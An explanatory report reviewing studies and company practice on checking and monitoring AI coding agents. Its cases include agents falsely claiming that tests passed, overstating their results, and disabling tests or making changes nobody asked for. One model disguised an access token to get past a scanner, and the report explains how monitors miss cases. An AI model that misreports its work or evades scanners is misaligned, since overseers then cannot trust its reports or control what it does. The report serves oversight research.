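In the discount-code session, the agent wrote that all tests passed, although it had run none since its last edit. In *Soei*, an October preprint, Khan and Kumar (2026) of Intel propose a logging system of the same name. They ran a prototype over every agent session stored on Khan's workstation and measured how often agents stopped work without checking their last edit.

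### 45 sessions from one developer

The sessions ran from 23 April to 5 October 2026 and used Copilot's agent mode in VS Code. All were real work, including web portals, editor extensions and scripts for testing chips. Khan and Kumar divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each lasting from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of them.

An episode counts as unverified if the agent successfully edited code and then didn't run a check after its last edit. An earlier test doesn't count, because it ran on different code. Khan and Kumar otherwise accept almost anything as a check: a test, a build, a linter, a run of the changed script, an attempt to import a module, a request to a local server or a look at the page in a browser.

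The final rules flagged 224 of the 893 episodes (25.1%). Only 166 of the 3,697 checks (4.5%) were formal tests. Far more often, the agent ran the changed program (40.3%), looked at it in a browser (20.5%) or checked that a module would import (15.6%). A company that searched such logs only for test commands would miss most of the agent's checks.

The agent also kept a to-do list. It marked 322 items complete after editing files for them, and 186 of those (57.8%) had no check between the edits and the mark. If an agent finishes four items, marks each one and then runs the tests once, all four items count as unchecked but the episode counts as verified. Such batches may explain much of the gap between 57.8% and 25.1%. Even so, a dashboard that showed completed items as finished work would often have done so before the work was checked.

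### How the estimate fell from 42% to 23%

The first version of the rules flagged 42.1% of code-editing episodes. Khan tested the rules by drawing 30 flagged episodes at random and reading the tool names and shortened commands after the last edit. In ten of the 30, the agent had in fact run a check.

| Version of the rules | Episodes flagged | Share of 893 | Correct flags in an audit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
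| 1 | 376 | 42.1% | 20 |
| 2 | 245 | 27.4% | No audit |
| 3 | 245 | 27.4% | 22 |
| 4 | 224 | 25.1% | 25 |

Some of the missed checks were import commands and temporary scripts that didn't look like tests. Version 2 recognised these and build commands. Version 3 stopped counting a deployment as a run of the program, and version 4 added browser checks, requests to local servers and runs of edited PowerShell scripts.

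Khan also audited 30 episodes that version 4 had labelled verified, and 29 of them were. Together, the two audits give a corrected estimate. Of the flagged episodes, 25 in 30 were truly unverified, and so was 1 in 30 of the rest:

0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 = 0.209 + 0.025 = 0.234

The corrected figure is therefore 23.4%, or about 209 episodes. Its 95% interval is wide, from 17.1% to 35.7%, mainly because each audit was small. For example, 29 correct labels out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of nearly 17%. At that rate, about 110 of the 669 episodes labelled verified would have had no real check. The interval accounts only for errors in the labels, not for how other developers' sessions might differ.

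Khan probably knew which answer the rules had given when he did the audits, because the sampling script takes the label as an input. Khan and Kumar nevertheless call the audits blind. Khan was also judging his own sessions for a paper that proposes a remedy. It is some reassurance, though, that the audits led to revisions that made the problem look smaller.

### Unverified does not mean wrong

Khan and Kumar did not measure how many of the unverified changes were faulty. Khan may have tested some of them by hand, which the agent's logs can't show, so the share of changes that nobody checked is probably below 23.4%.

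Other weaknesses make the figure look too good. The prototype records that a check ran, but not whether it passed. If the discount agent had rerun the tests after its second edit, seen them fail and stopped, its episode would have counted as verified. A successful import would also have counted as verification, even though it shows almost nothing about when a discount code expires. The share of episodes that ended with a relevant, passing check is probably well below the remaining 76.6%.

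All of this evidence comes from one person and one product. Khan and Kumar present it as a pilot, but they also use it to support a scheme in which agents would earn levels of autonomy through such evidence. Their data show that logs can reveal missing checks, but they haven't tested whether developers accept fewer faulty changes when they can see which claims lack a check. They propose an experiment with at least 16 developers to test this.

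As support from a different setting, they cite *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which they describe as finding missing or disordered verification in 10.7% of successful benchmark runs. The original result is less directly about verification. *AgentLens* studied 1,136 runs in which OpenHands, an open-source agent, worked on bug fixes from real projects and produced final code that passed the benchmark's tests. It scored each run on how orderly it was and how closely it resembled other successful runs on the same task, and called the 122 lowest-scoring runs (10.7%) "Lucky Passes".

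A run could score badly for repeating failed edits or for taking an unusual but valid route. The scoring flagged 94.3% of the 122 Lucky Passes for missing verification, but only 57 had no verification step at all, which is 5% of all successful runs. The true share of successful runs without verification may be higher, because the published breakdown doesn't cover the other successful runs. The definition of verification also differs from Soei's, since rereading an edited file can count.

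All 57 of those runs passed the benchmark's tests, so skipping a check doesn't mean the code is broken. But passing the tests is also weak evidence that the code works. One Lucky Pass counted as a success even though the agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug and never edited the program's source.

### When the report itself is false

An agent can leave its work unchecked and honestly say so. Khan and Kumar did not compare the agent's closing messages with what it had done. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, made that comparison for 435 reports from developers' real sessions. One researcher checked the claims in each report against the session's records, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records supported. A missing test alone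 did not make a claim unfaithful.

Of the reports examined, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Some of these claims were minor. In a separate collection of 339 disputed claims, one agent had miscounted its to-do files, but 69.3% of the claims overstated what the agent had achieved.

Many of these claims came with real work and passing checks. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and told the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. Both pieces of work would probably count as verified under Soei's rules. To catch such errors, somebody has to compare each claim with the check behind it.

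Correcting a false claim took a median of three more messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent activity, although the average activity time was nearly 13 minutes. These figures exclude the user's own time between messages and cover only errors that a user noticed.

The logs often contained enough information to expose the unfaithful claims. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports, the preceding records and guidance on common types of error, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. Both tests left out claims that the records couldn't settle, so a company should expect to miss a larger share than the model did in these tests.

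Yang and colleagues' sessions came from public repositories whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and company projects may differ. The same limitation applies to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 problems to which the developer visibly objected. Of those problems, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message. The two studies are not independent evidence, because Yang and colleagues drew their sessions from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used.

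Benchmarks can show how often agents claim success after failing, because a program checks the outcome. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to carry out tasks in apps such as email and payments. Agents claimed success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs in which they stated an outcome. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, so current rates may be quite different.

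These percentages have different denominators:

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Kumar | No check after the last edit | Episodes with code edits | 23.4% |
| Sahoo and colleagues | A low score for working method | Successful benchmark runs | 10.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | An inaccurate report by the agent | Problems to which developers objected | 22.6% |
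| Advani | A claim of success | Failed runs with a stated outcome | 75.8% |

Advani's figure looks the worst because it covers only failed runs. If 10% of an agent's runs failed and the agent claimed success in 75.8% of those, 7.6% of all its runs would end in a false claim of success.

Reports of failure may deserve more trust than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program although it had never run the delivered version. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14% by the rule of three, but the pattern makes sense because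 an agent that admits failure is claiming less.

### Failed edits, hand-offs and passwords

Session logs can also show failed actions that a report leaves out. In Khan's sessions, 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file (1.1%) either failed or never finished. A log that records an edit when the agent requests it would show all 40 as made. Soei therefore waits for the result before it counts an edit as made.

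Logs can also show when one session builds on another's work. Khan and Kumar found 292 cases in which one session read a file that another had last written. These cases linked 24 pairs of sessions, and the median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. If the first session left an unchecked mistake in the file, the second might build on it more than a week later.

A simpler method is to assume a hand-off whenever one session starts within ten minutes of another ending. This flagged seven pairs, including only six of the 24 that the file-based method found. But the comparison can't show how many hand-offs the file-based method missed, because it uses that method's pairs as the reference. The file-based method also identifies a file only by its path, so it would link two sessions even if somebody had completely rewritten the file in between.

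Khan and Kumar also found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records, spread across 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were human prompts, while 654 were messages from the agent and 628 were inputs to its tools. Once a secret enters a session, the agent may repeat it many times. 208 of the matches were in recognisable token formats, but they came from only five different tokens. Some of the remaining matches may be harmless, since the search also covered ordinary password assignments and Khan and Kumar only counted the matches.

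A search like this can also miss secrets. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes an agent that listed the running programs while debugging. One of the listed commands contained an access key as a fallback value, so the key ended up in the transcript. A scanner that looks only for simple assignments such as "api_key=" can miss a key in this form.

### A record that keeps the evidence without the text

By default, Soei stores no prompts, messages, commands or tool output, and it replaces file paths with scrambled identifiers. It classifies each command before discarding the text, then stores only a label such as "test". The record can therefore distinguish `npm test` from `npm install` without containing either command, which solves a problem with Claude Code's default logs.

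The record is also designed to reveal tampering. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Soei computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, followed by entry n)

If somebody changes a log entry to show a failed edit as successful, the entry no longer matches its hash. Recomputing the hash breaks the link to the next entry, so every later hash would have to be recomputed too. Khan and Kumar changed one entry in the middle of their record, and the software detected the change.

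Khan and Kumar's record of all 45 sessions had 42,398 entries and took up 15.2 MB, about 20% of the size of the raw transcripts. A single laptop core processed the transcripts in 2.34 seconds, wrote the record in 0.45 seconds and checked the whole chain in 0.34 seconds. A search of the record for the credential patterns found no matches. If 1,000 engineers used agents as much as Khan did, their records would take up about 34 GB a year, which is very little for a company of that size. Khan and Kumar have not yet tested collecting records from many machines and different agents, so these figures leave out the resources that would take.

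The test did not cover the case where someone can rewrite the entire file. That person could change an entry in the chain and recompute every later hash in about a second on the same laptop. To prevent this, a company could regularly copy the latest hash to a server that engineers can't alter. Even then, the chain can't reveal an action that the software never recorded.

Discarding the text also makes mistakes in the labels hard to correct. Khan and Kumar were able to revise their rules three times because they still had the raw transcripts. If they had kept only the record made with the first version, they could not have discovered that 42.1% was too high. A company that adopts this design should probably keep a small sample of full transcripts, with tightly restricted access, until it has audited its own rules.

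## How do shared workflow templates work, and do they make agents more reliable?

A log can show that the agent in the discount-code session never tested its last edit. A shared template might prevent this, because its maintainer can change how every engineer's agent handles tests. The maintainer could add an instruction, package a testing procedure as a skill, have the harness run the tests whenever the agent stops, or block the pull request until the tests pass. These options differ mainly in how much they depend on the model following instructions.

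### From instructions to gates

Agents often ignore written instructions, as Voria and colleagues found, but instructions can still strongly affect which tools an agent uses. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that agents ran uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

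A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, often accompanied by scripts, templates or reference documents. The harness first gives the agent a short description of each skill, and the agent opens the rest if the skill looks relevant. This keeps long procedures out of the conversation until the agent needs them, but the agent may never open the right skill. Scripts in the folder also run only if the agent decides to run them.

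A fixed step, such as a hook or a command in a surrounding script, doesn't depend on that decision. If its result also determines whether the change can proceed, the step is a gate.

| Form | Example for the discount code | If the agent doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Run the tests after your last edit" | The tests don't run |
| Skill | A testing procedure with a script that starts the test database | The tests don't run |
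| Fixed step | The harness runs `npm test` when the agent stops | The tests run, but failing code can still go to review |
| Gate | No pull request opens until `npm test` passes | Failing code goes no further |

A gate guarantees that a check ran, but the number of faults it removes depends on the check. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are faulty and the tests detect six. The agent repairs three, and the gate stops the other three. Of the 97 changes that go through, four are faulty, so the fault rate falls from 10% to about 4%. The same gate would remove no faults in a repository with no tests, and few if the agent can edit the tests until they pass.

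### One change at Stripe

The payments company Stripe combines several of these forms in what it calls blueprints, which are workflows written in code where some steps run an agent and others run ordinary programs. Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part account by the engineer Alistair Gray, describes the unattended agents that work this way.

Among other jobs, these agents repair flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. When Stripe's continuous integration (CI) system, which tests every pushed change, detects a flaky test, it creates a ticket with a button that starts an agent. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* explains what happens after an engineer presses the button.

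| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Reserve an isolated cloud machine with Stripe's code already loaded | Fixed code |
| Fetch documents and tickets linked in the request | Fixed code |
| Find the cause and edit the code | Agent |
| Run selected linters before the push | Fixed code |
| Push the change, run the relevant tests and apply any automatic fixes | Fixed code |
| Repair the remaining failures, once | Agent |
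| Push and test again | Fixed code |
| Review the result and ask a second engineer to review it | People |

During its own steps, the agent can choose how to work. It doesn't ask for permission to run commands, because its machine has no access to production systems or real customer data. Nearly all of Stripe's rule files apply only to particular directories or file types, so the agent picks up instructions as it moves through the code. Rules that applied everywhere would fill the model's context before the agent started work. Stripe also gives the agent only a small selection of the nearly 500 tools on its internal server.

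After the second test run, the change goes back to the engineer even if some tests still fail. Gray argues that more rounds would take time and money for diminishing returns, but gives no figures for how often the second attempt succeeds.

The blueprint ensures that tests run after the agent's last edit, a step missing from the discount-code session, but it can't ensure that the repair is good. If the agent fixed the flaky test by deleting the line that sometimes failed, the linters and tests would pass, and only the two reviewers could catch the problem.

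Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. By May 2026, Background Agents' *Stripe Minions* (2026), the page for a talk by Gray, put the number of agent-written pull requests in the thousands. Neither figure is strong evidence of reliability, because the number of merged pull requests could be just as high if engineers threw away half of all attempts.

### Spotify's verifiers and judge

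Spotify has published a rejection rate. The company already had a system for making simple changes across many repositories, but more complex migrations still took a lot of manual work. Its *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) introduces the coding agent it built to do that work.

Spotify's software runs a set of verifiers, which format, build and test the code, before the agent can open a pull request. If any verifier fails, no pull request opens. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) explains that each verifier activates automatically for a particular type of project. A pom.xml file, for example, activates the verifier for Maven, a Java build tool. The agent can also request verification while it works, without needing to know which build system the project uses. It receives either a short success message or the relevant errors.

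Some agents passed these checks while doing things nobody had asked for, such as restructuring code or disabling flaky tests. Spotify therefore added a language model judge that compares the change with the original prompt. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected its work in about half of those, leaving roughly one session in eight with an unresolved veto.

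The judge most often vetoed changes because the agent had done work outside the prompt. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so these rates can't show how many vetoes were justified or how many bad changes it approved. The rates suggest that a workflow with tests alone would have sent many unrequested changes to reviewers.

A later instalment of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* shows how much the verifiers depend on the code they check. A team had to move about 1,800 data pipelines off two old datasets. One of the pipelines' three frameworks, Scio, varied so much between teams that the engineers couldn't write a workable prompt for it, so they dropped it from the automated migration. The other two frameworks were more uniform, but their repositories rarely had unit tests, so the agent couldn't check its work and the teams that owned the pipelines had to test each change by hand.

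The context file also took several attempts. The team first had Claude adapt a migration guide written for human engineers, but the agent often chose the wrong replacement for an old field. The agent did much better once the file listed every replacement in tables. Where a choice needed human judgement, the team instructed the agent to leave the field unchanged and add a comment linking to the guide.

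The team rolled out 240 pull requests this way. Spotify estimates that this saved ten engineering weeks, but it also estimated that migrating all three frameworks by hand would take ten engineering weeks, so the actual saving was probably smaller.

### Block's prepared repositories

Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, focused more on guidance. AI Engineer's *Building an Autonomous Engineering Org* (2026) reports on a talk by Angie Jones, who led the work. In mid-2025, agents at Block could write a feature but often ignored the team's conventions, so engineers were reluctant to delegate to them.

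Jones chose about 50 engineers from important teams, who each agreed to spend at least 30% of their time on the problem. They gave their repositories instruction files, rules, reusable commands and guidance for AI reviewers, and labelled pull requests that involved AI. In large repositories, a top-level file held the shared rules, and each service had its own additional rules. Patterns that worked for web code didn't always work for mobile apps, so each engineer chose what suited their repository. Teams with similar code then settled on common parts.

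Block made its checks more uniform as pull requests increased. It turned on automatic Codex review across its repositories, and a separate agent fixed the problems Codex found before a person looked at the change. Jones says this reduced complaints about sloppy pull requests, but review capacity remained a problem.

| Company | Fixed | Left to the agent | Published rate of rejection or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
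| Stripe | Isolated machine, linters, at most two rounds of CI | Finding and writing the change, one attempt at repairs | None |
| Spotify | Verifiers, judge, opening the pull request | Writing the change | Judge vetoes about 25% of sessions; agents correct about half of these |
| Block | AI review followed by a repair agent | Most of the method, with guidance from the repository | None |

After three months, Block reported 21 times as many automated pull requests, 69% more AI-written code and a 37% rise in reported time savings. The talk gave no starting values or measurement methods, and none of these figures measures failures.

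### Owners, versions and checks before installation

Somebody has to keep a template up to date. Block gave that job to its 50 chosen engineers. At Salesforce, a team that moved 33 interfaces to a new system kept its agents' rules in text files with worked examples. The team updated these files after every round of review comments, so that later changes needed fewer corrections. Other teams benefit from such updates only if they receive the new version and can tell which version they have.

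*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes managing agent configuration like software packages. A central registry holds one approved copy of each agent definition or skill. When an engineer installs one, the software computes the file's hash and stops if it differs from the registry's. It then searches the file for 13 patterns typical of passwords and access keys, and stops if it finds one. Each agent definition also has a permission level, and the installation fails if a read-only definition requests command-line access.

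The software records the installed version in a lockfile, which fixes the version a project uses, and adds an entry to a log. It can also convert one definition into the formats of seven coding tools. For larger jobs, another program divides the work into phases and starts each phase only after the previous one has ended. It allows three automatic repair attempts before a person has to step in.

To test the system, Madatha altered 10 files, gave 15 agent definitions more tools than their level allowed and wrote 20 forbidden commands or file paths. The system caught all 45 violations. Madatha points out that the violations were designed to trigger the checks, so the tests don't measure whether teams that use the system have fewer failures. The only worked example is a project with 26 requirements, in which a gate blocked a merge because one requirement had no recorded test.

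Several of the protections are weaker than they first appear:

- The lockfile's signature uses a key on the engineer's own machine by default, so any program running under her account could forge it.
- Madatha describes the log as hash-chained, but in the published checking procedure each hash covers only its own entry. Unlike with Soei's chain, somebody could delete an entry without breaking the others.
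- The link between a requirement, its code and its tests relies on the agent to record which files it changed.
- Claude Code refuses tools outside an agent's permitted list, while Codex and several other tools have little or no such enforcement. The same restriction may therefore be a gate in one tool and little more than an instruction in another.

None of these checks measures whether a template makes the agent better at its work. To find out, the owner has to run the same tasks with the old and new versions. Based on Liu and Han's calculations, reliably detecting a 12-point gain would take roughly a hundred tasks, so most teams could test major changes but not every edit.

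### Faulty and malicious templates

A fault in a template reaches everyone who uses it. A malicious skill can do more harm than a careless one because it may include scripts that run with the agent's permissions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, compared with 37,000 in a count from January 2026. A hash check confirms that a downloaded skill is the version somebody approved, but it offers no protection if nobody read the skill carefully before approving it.

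Madatha's system also scores how similar a file is to its last reviewed version, to measure drift. The score is the number of distinct words that both versions contain, divided by the number that appear in either. The system rates the risk as low if the score is 0.8 or higher. If an attacker adds a harmful instruction containing ten new words to a file with 100 distinct words, the score is 100/110, or 0.91, which counts as low risk. The attacker could add up to 25 new words before the rating changed. Deleting the word "never" from a sentence might not affect the score at all, if the word also appears elsewhere. Any such edit changes the file's hash, so it seems safer to have a person read every change to a shared template than to rely on the score.

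Madatha also surveyed 10,008 public repositories and found that about 10% of their configuration files were exact copies of files in independent repositories. Correcting the original file doesn't change the copies. Text that looked like a password or access key appeared in 3.18% of repositories, but nobody had checked the matches by hand.

Madatha presents the 10% as a finding about agent configuration, but it is a share of 30,581 files, of which 24,436 were ordinary build and test scripts and only 6,145 were agent files. The 3,075 copies could include anywhere from none of the agent files to about half of them. The figure for passwords has the same problem, because only 846 of the repositories contained any agent configuration. The survey shows that developers copy configuration without keeping track of it, but not how often they do so with agents' instructions, and it didn't cover malicious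 skills.

### Experiments on skills

*SkillsBench* is the largest controlled test of skills discussed here. Li and colleagues ran 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills people had prepared for that kind of work. A program checked whether each attempt succeeded.

The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. On the 16 software engineering tasks, the gain was smaller, from 37.6% to 49.2%. Skills removed about a fifth of the failures on those tasks (11.6 of 62.4 points).

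The gain will probably be smaller on a company's everyday work. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raised the average gain. They also gave each agent only the skills for its task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used the same benchmark but made agents choose between relevant and distracting skills, or search a collection of 34,000. The benefit fell substantially, even when the right skills were available.

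Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, compared with using no skills, in the three combinations where Li and colleagues tested them. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written, writing it took effort away from the task, or the skill stated errors as fact. The size of the loss is uncertain, because *SoK* (2026) reports a drop of only 1.3 points in an earlier edition of the benchmark.

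Models can apparently produce good skills if they have a way to improve them. *Skill∞* (2026) presents a method that starts from a generic skill and optimises it automatically. On the same benchmark, agents succeeded 60.7% of the time with the resulting skills, compared with 56.4% with skills that people had prepared and 45.5% with no skills. The method's developers ran this test themselves, but the result suggests that repeated revision may matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.

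Skills can also do harm. In the current edition of *SkillsBench*, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of the 54 attempts at that task per condition, which could easily be chance. In the earlier edition, one task had a drop of 39.3 points. *SoK* attributes such losses to skills that gave conflicting guidance on work the model could already do well.

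Li and colleagues read the attempts on tasks that went worse with skills and found plausible causes. Some skills prescribed an unnecessarily elaborate procedure, some replaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used, and some directed the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. The researchers recommend that a skill state when it applies and offer a simpler alternative.

### Experiments on instruction files

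Instruction files have had weaker results than skills. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted every task with the developers' file, with a file the agent had generated, and with no file. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from better-known projects, with and without a generated file.

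| Guidance | Source | Change in success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human-prepared skills, all tasks | Li and colleagues | +16.6 |
| Human-prepared skills, software engineering tasks | Li and colleagues | +11.6 |
| Skills the agents wrote for themselves | Li and colleagues | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| Automatically optimised skills | *Skill∞* | +15.2 |
| Developers' instruction files | Gloaguen and colleagues | +2.4, not significant |
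| Generated instruction files | Gloaguen and colleagues | −0.5 and −2, not significant |

If the developers' files made no difference, a gap of at least 2.4 points would still occur by chance about one time in five. Based on the reported probability, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6, so the files could still be useful. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the latest.

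The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20 to 23%, and developer-written files by up to 19%, because the agents read more files, searched more and ran more tests. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions an earlier study of Codex agents that found efficiency gains instead, but that study did not control for how the instructions reached the agent.

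Many of the files described the repository's layout, but this didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent couldn't learn from the project's existing documentation, such as an unusual convention.

The experiment measured only whether the finished code passed the tests. An instruction never to touch the customer database could prevent serious damage without raising the success rate. The extra tests may also have some value in real work, even if they didn't lead to more correct solutions, because a reviewer can see that they ran.

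### Why some guidance helps more

Guidance probably helps when it gives the model information it doesn't already have. In *SkillsBench*, skills added 28.8 points in natural science but much less in software engineering, which models' training data covers extensively. Most of the instruction files in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment described ordinary Python projects that the agent could explore for itself.

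How specific the guidance is probably matters too. An instruction file has to serve every task in a repository, while a skill can give the exact steps, settings and file formats for one kind of job. Short and standard-length skills in *SkillsBench* added about 20 points, but comprehensive documents added only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than tasks with fewer, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

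By this reasoning, large companies with a lot of their own software could benefit more than the experiments suggest. Stripe's code, for example, relies on internal libraries that no public model was trained on. Salesforce says that its internal benchmark shows "clear evidence" that curated skills improve accuracy and reliability on Salesforce-specific coding tasks and reduce unnecessary cost. The claim is plausible, but Salesforce doesn't describe the tasks or give any figures, so other companies can't use it to estimate their own gains.

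None of these experiments tests a gate. The evidence that gates improve reliability comes from the companies that built them, such as Spotify, which says that without its checks agents often produced code that didn't work. That claim is easier to believe than most, since a gate that builds the code will block any that fails to build. But Spotify doesn't report a failure rate for the pull requests that passed.

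### Do standards hold back better methods?

Engineers have good reasons to dislike compulsory templates. Jones warned that the next model or tool can make a practice obsolete, and some skills in *SkillsBench* replaced a method that worked better. If a company made those skills compulsory, its engineers might never discover the better method.

Madatha's survey offers some evidence that configuration goes stale. It found that 58% of the agent files had never changed after their first commit. Most were only a few months old, however, and a short file may not need changing. Adjusted for age, agent files changed modestly less often than build scripts, with a median of 0.4 commits a month compared with 0.6.

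The objection is much weaker when a template requires certain checks but leaves the method open. Stripe's teams can write their own blueprints for unusual migrations. Spotify's agent can write a change in any way that satisfies the verifiers and the judge. Every method has to pass the same checks, so a company can also compare the results if it labels each run with the method used.

Spotify's migration shows a drawback and a benefit of tighter standards. The company gave its agent no access to skills, to limit what could go wrong. This made the prompts long and contributed to the decision to leave out Scio, and Spotify has since begun to add skills. However, the two frameworks that teams used consistently were the ones the agent could migrate. Spotify concluded that it needed to standardise its data pipelines further, make tests compulsory and give the agent more flexibility.

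Fixed checks can also block good work. Spotify's judge vetoes changes that go beyond the prompt, and some of those may be improvements that a reviewer would have welcomed. A template's owner could have a person review a random sample of vetoed changes each month to see whether the judge is too strict. Checking whether it is too lenient would require a sample of approved changes.

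## What can monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

Spotify's judge compares a finished change with the original prompt, but it doesn't see the commands the agent ran. An agent could wipe a shared test database while working and still submit a change that the judge approves. To catch this, a monitor has to review the session as well as the code.

### When a monitor looks and how much it sees

Some monitors review sessions only after the sessions end. These monitors are easy to add because they need nothing but telemetry, and they never interrupt good work. But by the time they detect a harmful action, the agent has already taken it, so the company can only repair the damage and stop it from spreading.

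Other monitors review a session while it runs and can pause it. This limits the damage, but every false alarm holds up somebody's work. These monitors also need records quickly, and even Claude Code's five-second interval between event exports leaves them slightly behind the agent. If a single command could do serious harm, the check has to happen before it runs.

Monitors also differ in how much of a session they consider at once:

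| | One action | The whole run |
|---|---|---|
| During the session | Block a command that would delete a database | Pause an agent that keeps looking for ways around a restriction |
| After the session | List every overnight command that touched a live system | Find sessions in which no test followed the last edit |

Checks on single actions are fast, and simple rules are often enough. Checking a whole run takes more computation. A monitor that rereads a 40-step run after every step processes about 20 times as much text as the transcript contains, because each pass repeats all the earlier steps, as logged raw requests also do. Rereading after every tenth step cuts the text processed to 2.5 times the transcript, but the agent can take nine more steps before the monitor detects a problem. None of these monitors can review work that produces no telemetry.

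### How acceptable steps add up to harm

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why some customers receive duplicate invoices. The agent reads the affected customers' records, which it has permission to do. It saves 200 of them as test data, a normal way to reproduce a bug, and commits the file along with its fix. But the company publishes this repository as open source, so anyone can now read the customers' names and addresses. A monitor that checked each action separately would have found a permitted query, a new test file and a routine commit. To flag the commit, it would have needed information about where the data came from.

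A run can also go wrong because the agent left something out, such as the test in the discount-code session. Only a check on the whole run can find this kind of omission.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more deliberate case, in which a model working on a problem tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to it. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token, so the model disguised the token and the scanner no longer recognised it. The model wrote, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was disguising the token to get around the scanner. A monitor that read those messages would have had strong evidence of the evasion, although no single command looked forbidden.

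Checks on single actions can still catch many bad runs, because a run often contains several dangerous actions. If a check catches 60% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, it has a 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% chance of catching at least one in a run that contains three. But if the agent repeats a kind of command that the rules don't cover, the check will miss it every time.

False alarms add up in the same way. If a check wrongly stops one in 10,000 harmless actions, it will interrupt about 2% of harmless sessions with 200 actions and about 39% of those with 5,000. So a check that engineers barely notice in short sessions could make long unattended runs almost unusable.

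### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a month and ten of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

10 × 0.90 = 9 true alerts

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, finding nine harmful sessions would take the company about 168 hours. Reviewers would see an average of 111 false alerts for each real one, and would probably start to dismiss alerts quickly.

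A perfect catch rate would add only one true alert, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 900 false ones. For half of all alerts to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless sessions.

A company can instead send every flagged session to a second reviewer. If that reviewer has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about eight true alerts and ten false ones remain. People could review those in three hours, but the company would miss about two of the ten harmful sessions instead of one.

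| Arrangement | Harmful sessions caught, out of 10 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 |
| Two independent monitors, alert only if both flag | 8.1 | 10 |
| Two independent monitors, alert if either flags | 9.9 | 1,990 |
| Second reviewer repeats half of the false alarms | 8 to 9 | 500 |

The two reviewers' errors are probably not independent, because whatever made a harmless session look suspicious to the first is still there for the second. For example, both may flag a session in which an engineer deletes old test accounts in bulk. If the reviewers always agreed, the second review would remove no false alerts.

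Two AI reviewers may also excuse the same bad behaviour. METR used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that one agent described a deceptive pull request without making clear that it was deceptive. METR had another agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the original account might have overstated the problem. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

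Reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. One could read the transcript while another checks only network connections and file changes. A harmless session that looks strange in the transcript may look normal in the network records.

All of this assumes the company knows its monitor's error rates. It can estimate the false-alarm rate by having people check flagged sessions. The miss rate is harder to estimate because the missed session is one of nearly 99,000 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including it. The company therefore has to plant known cases and count how many the monitor flags.

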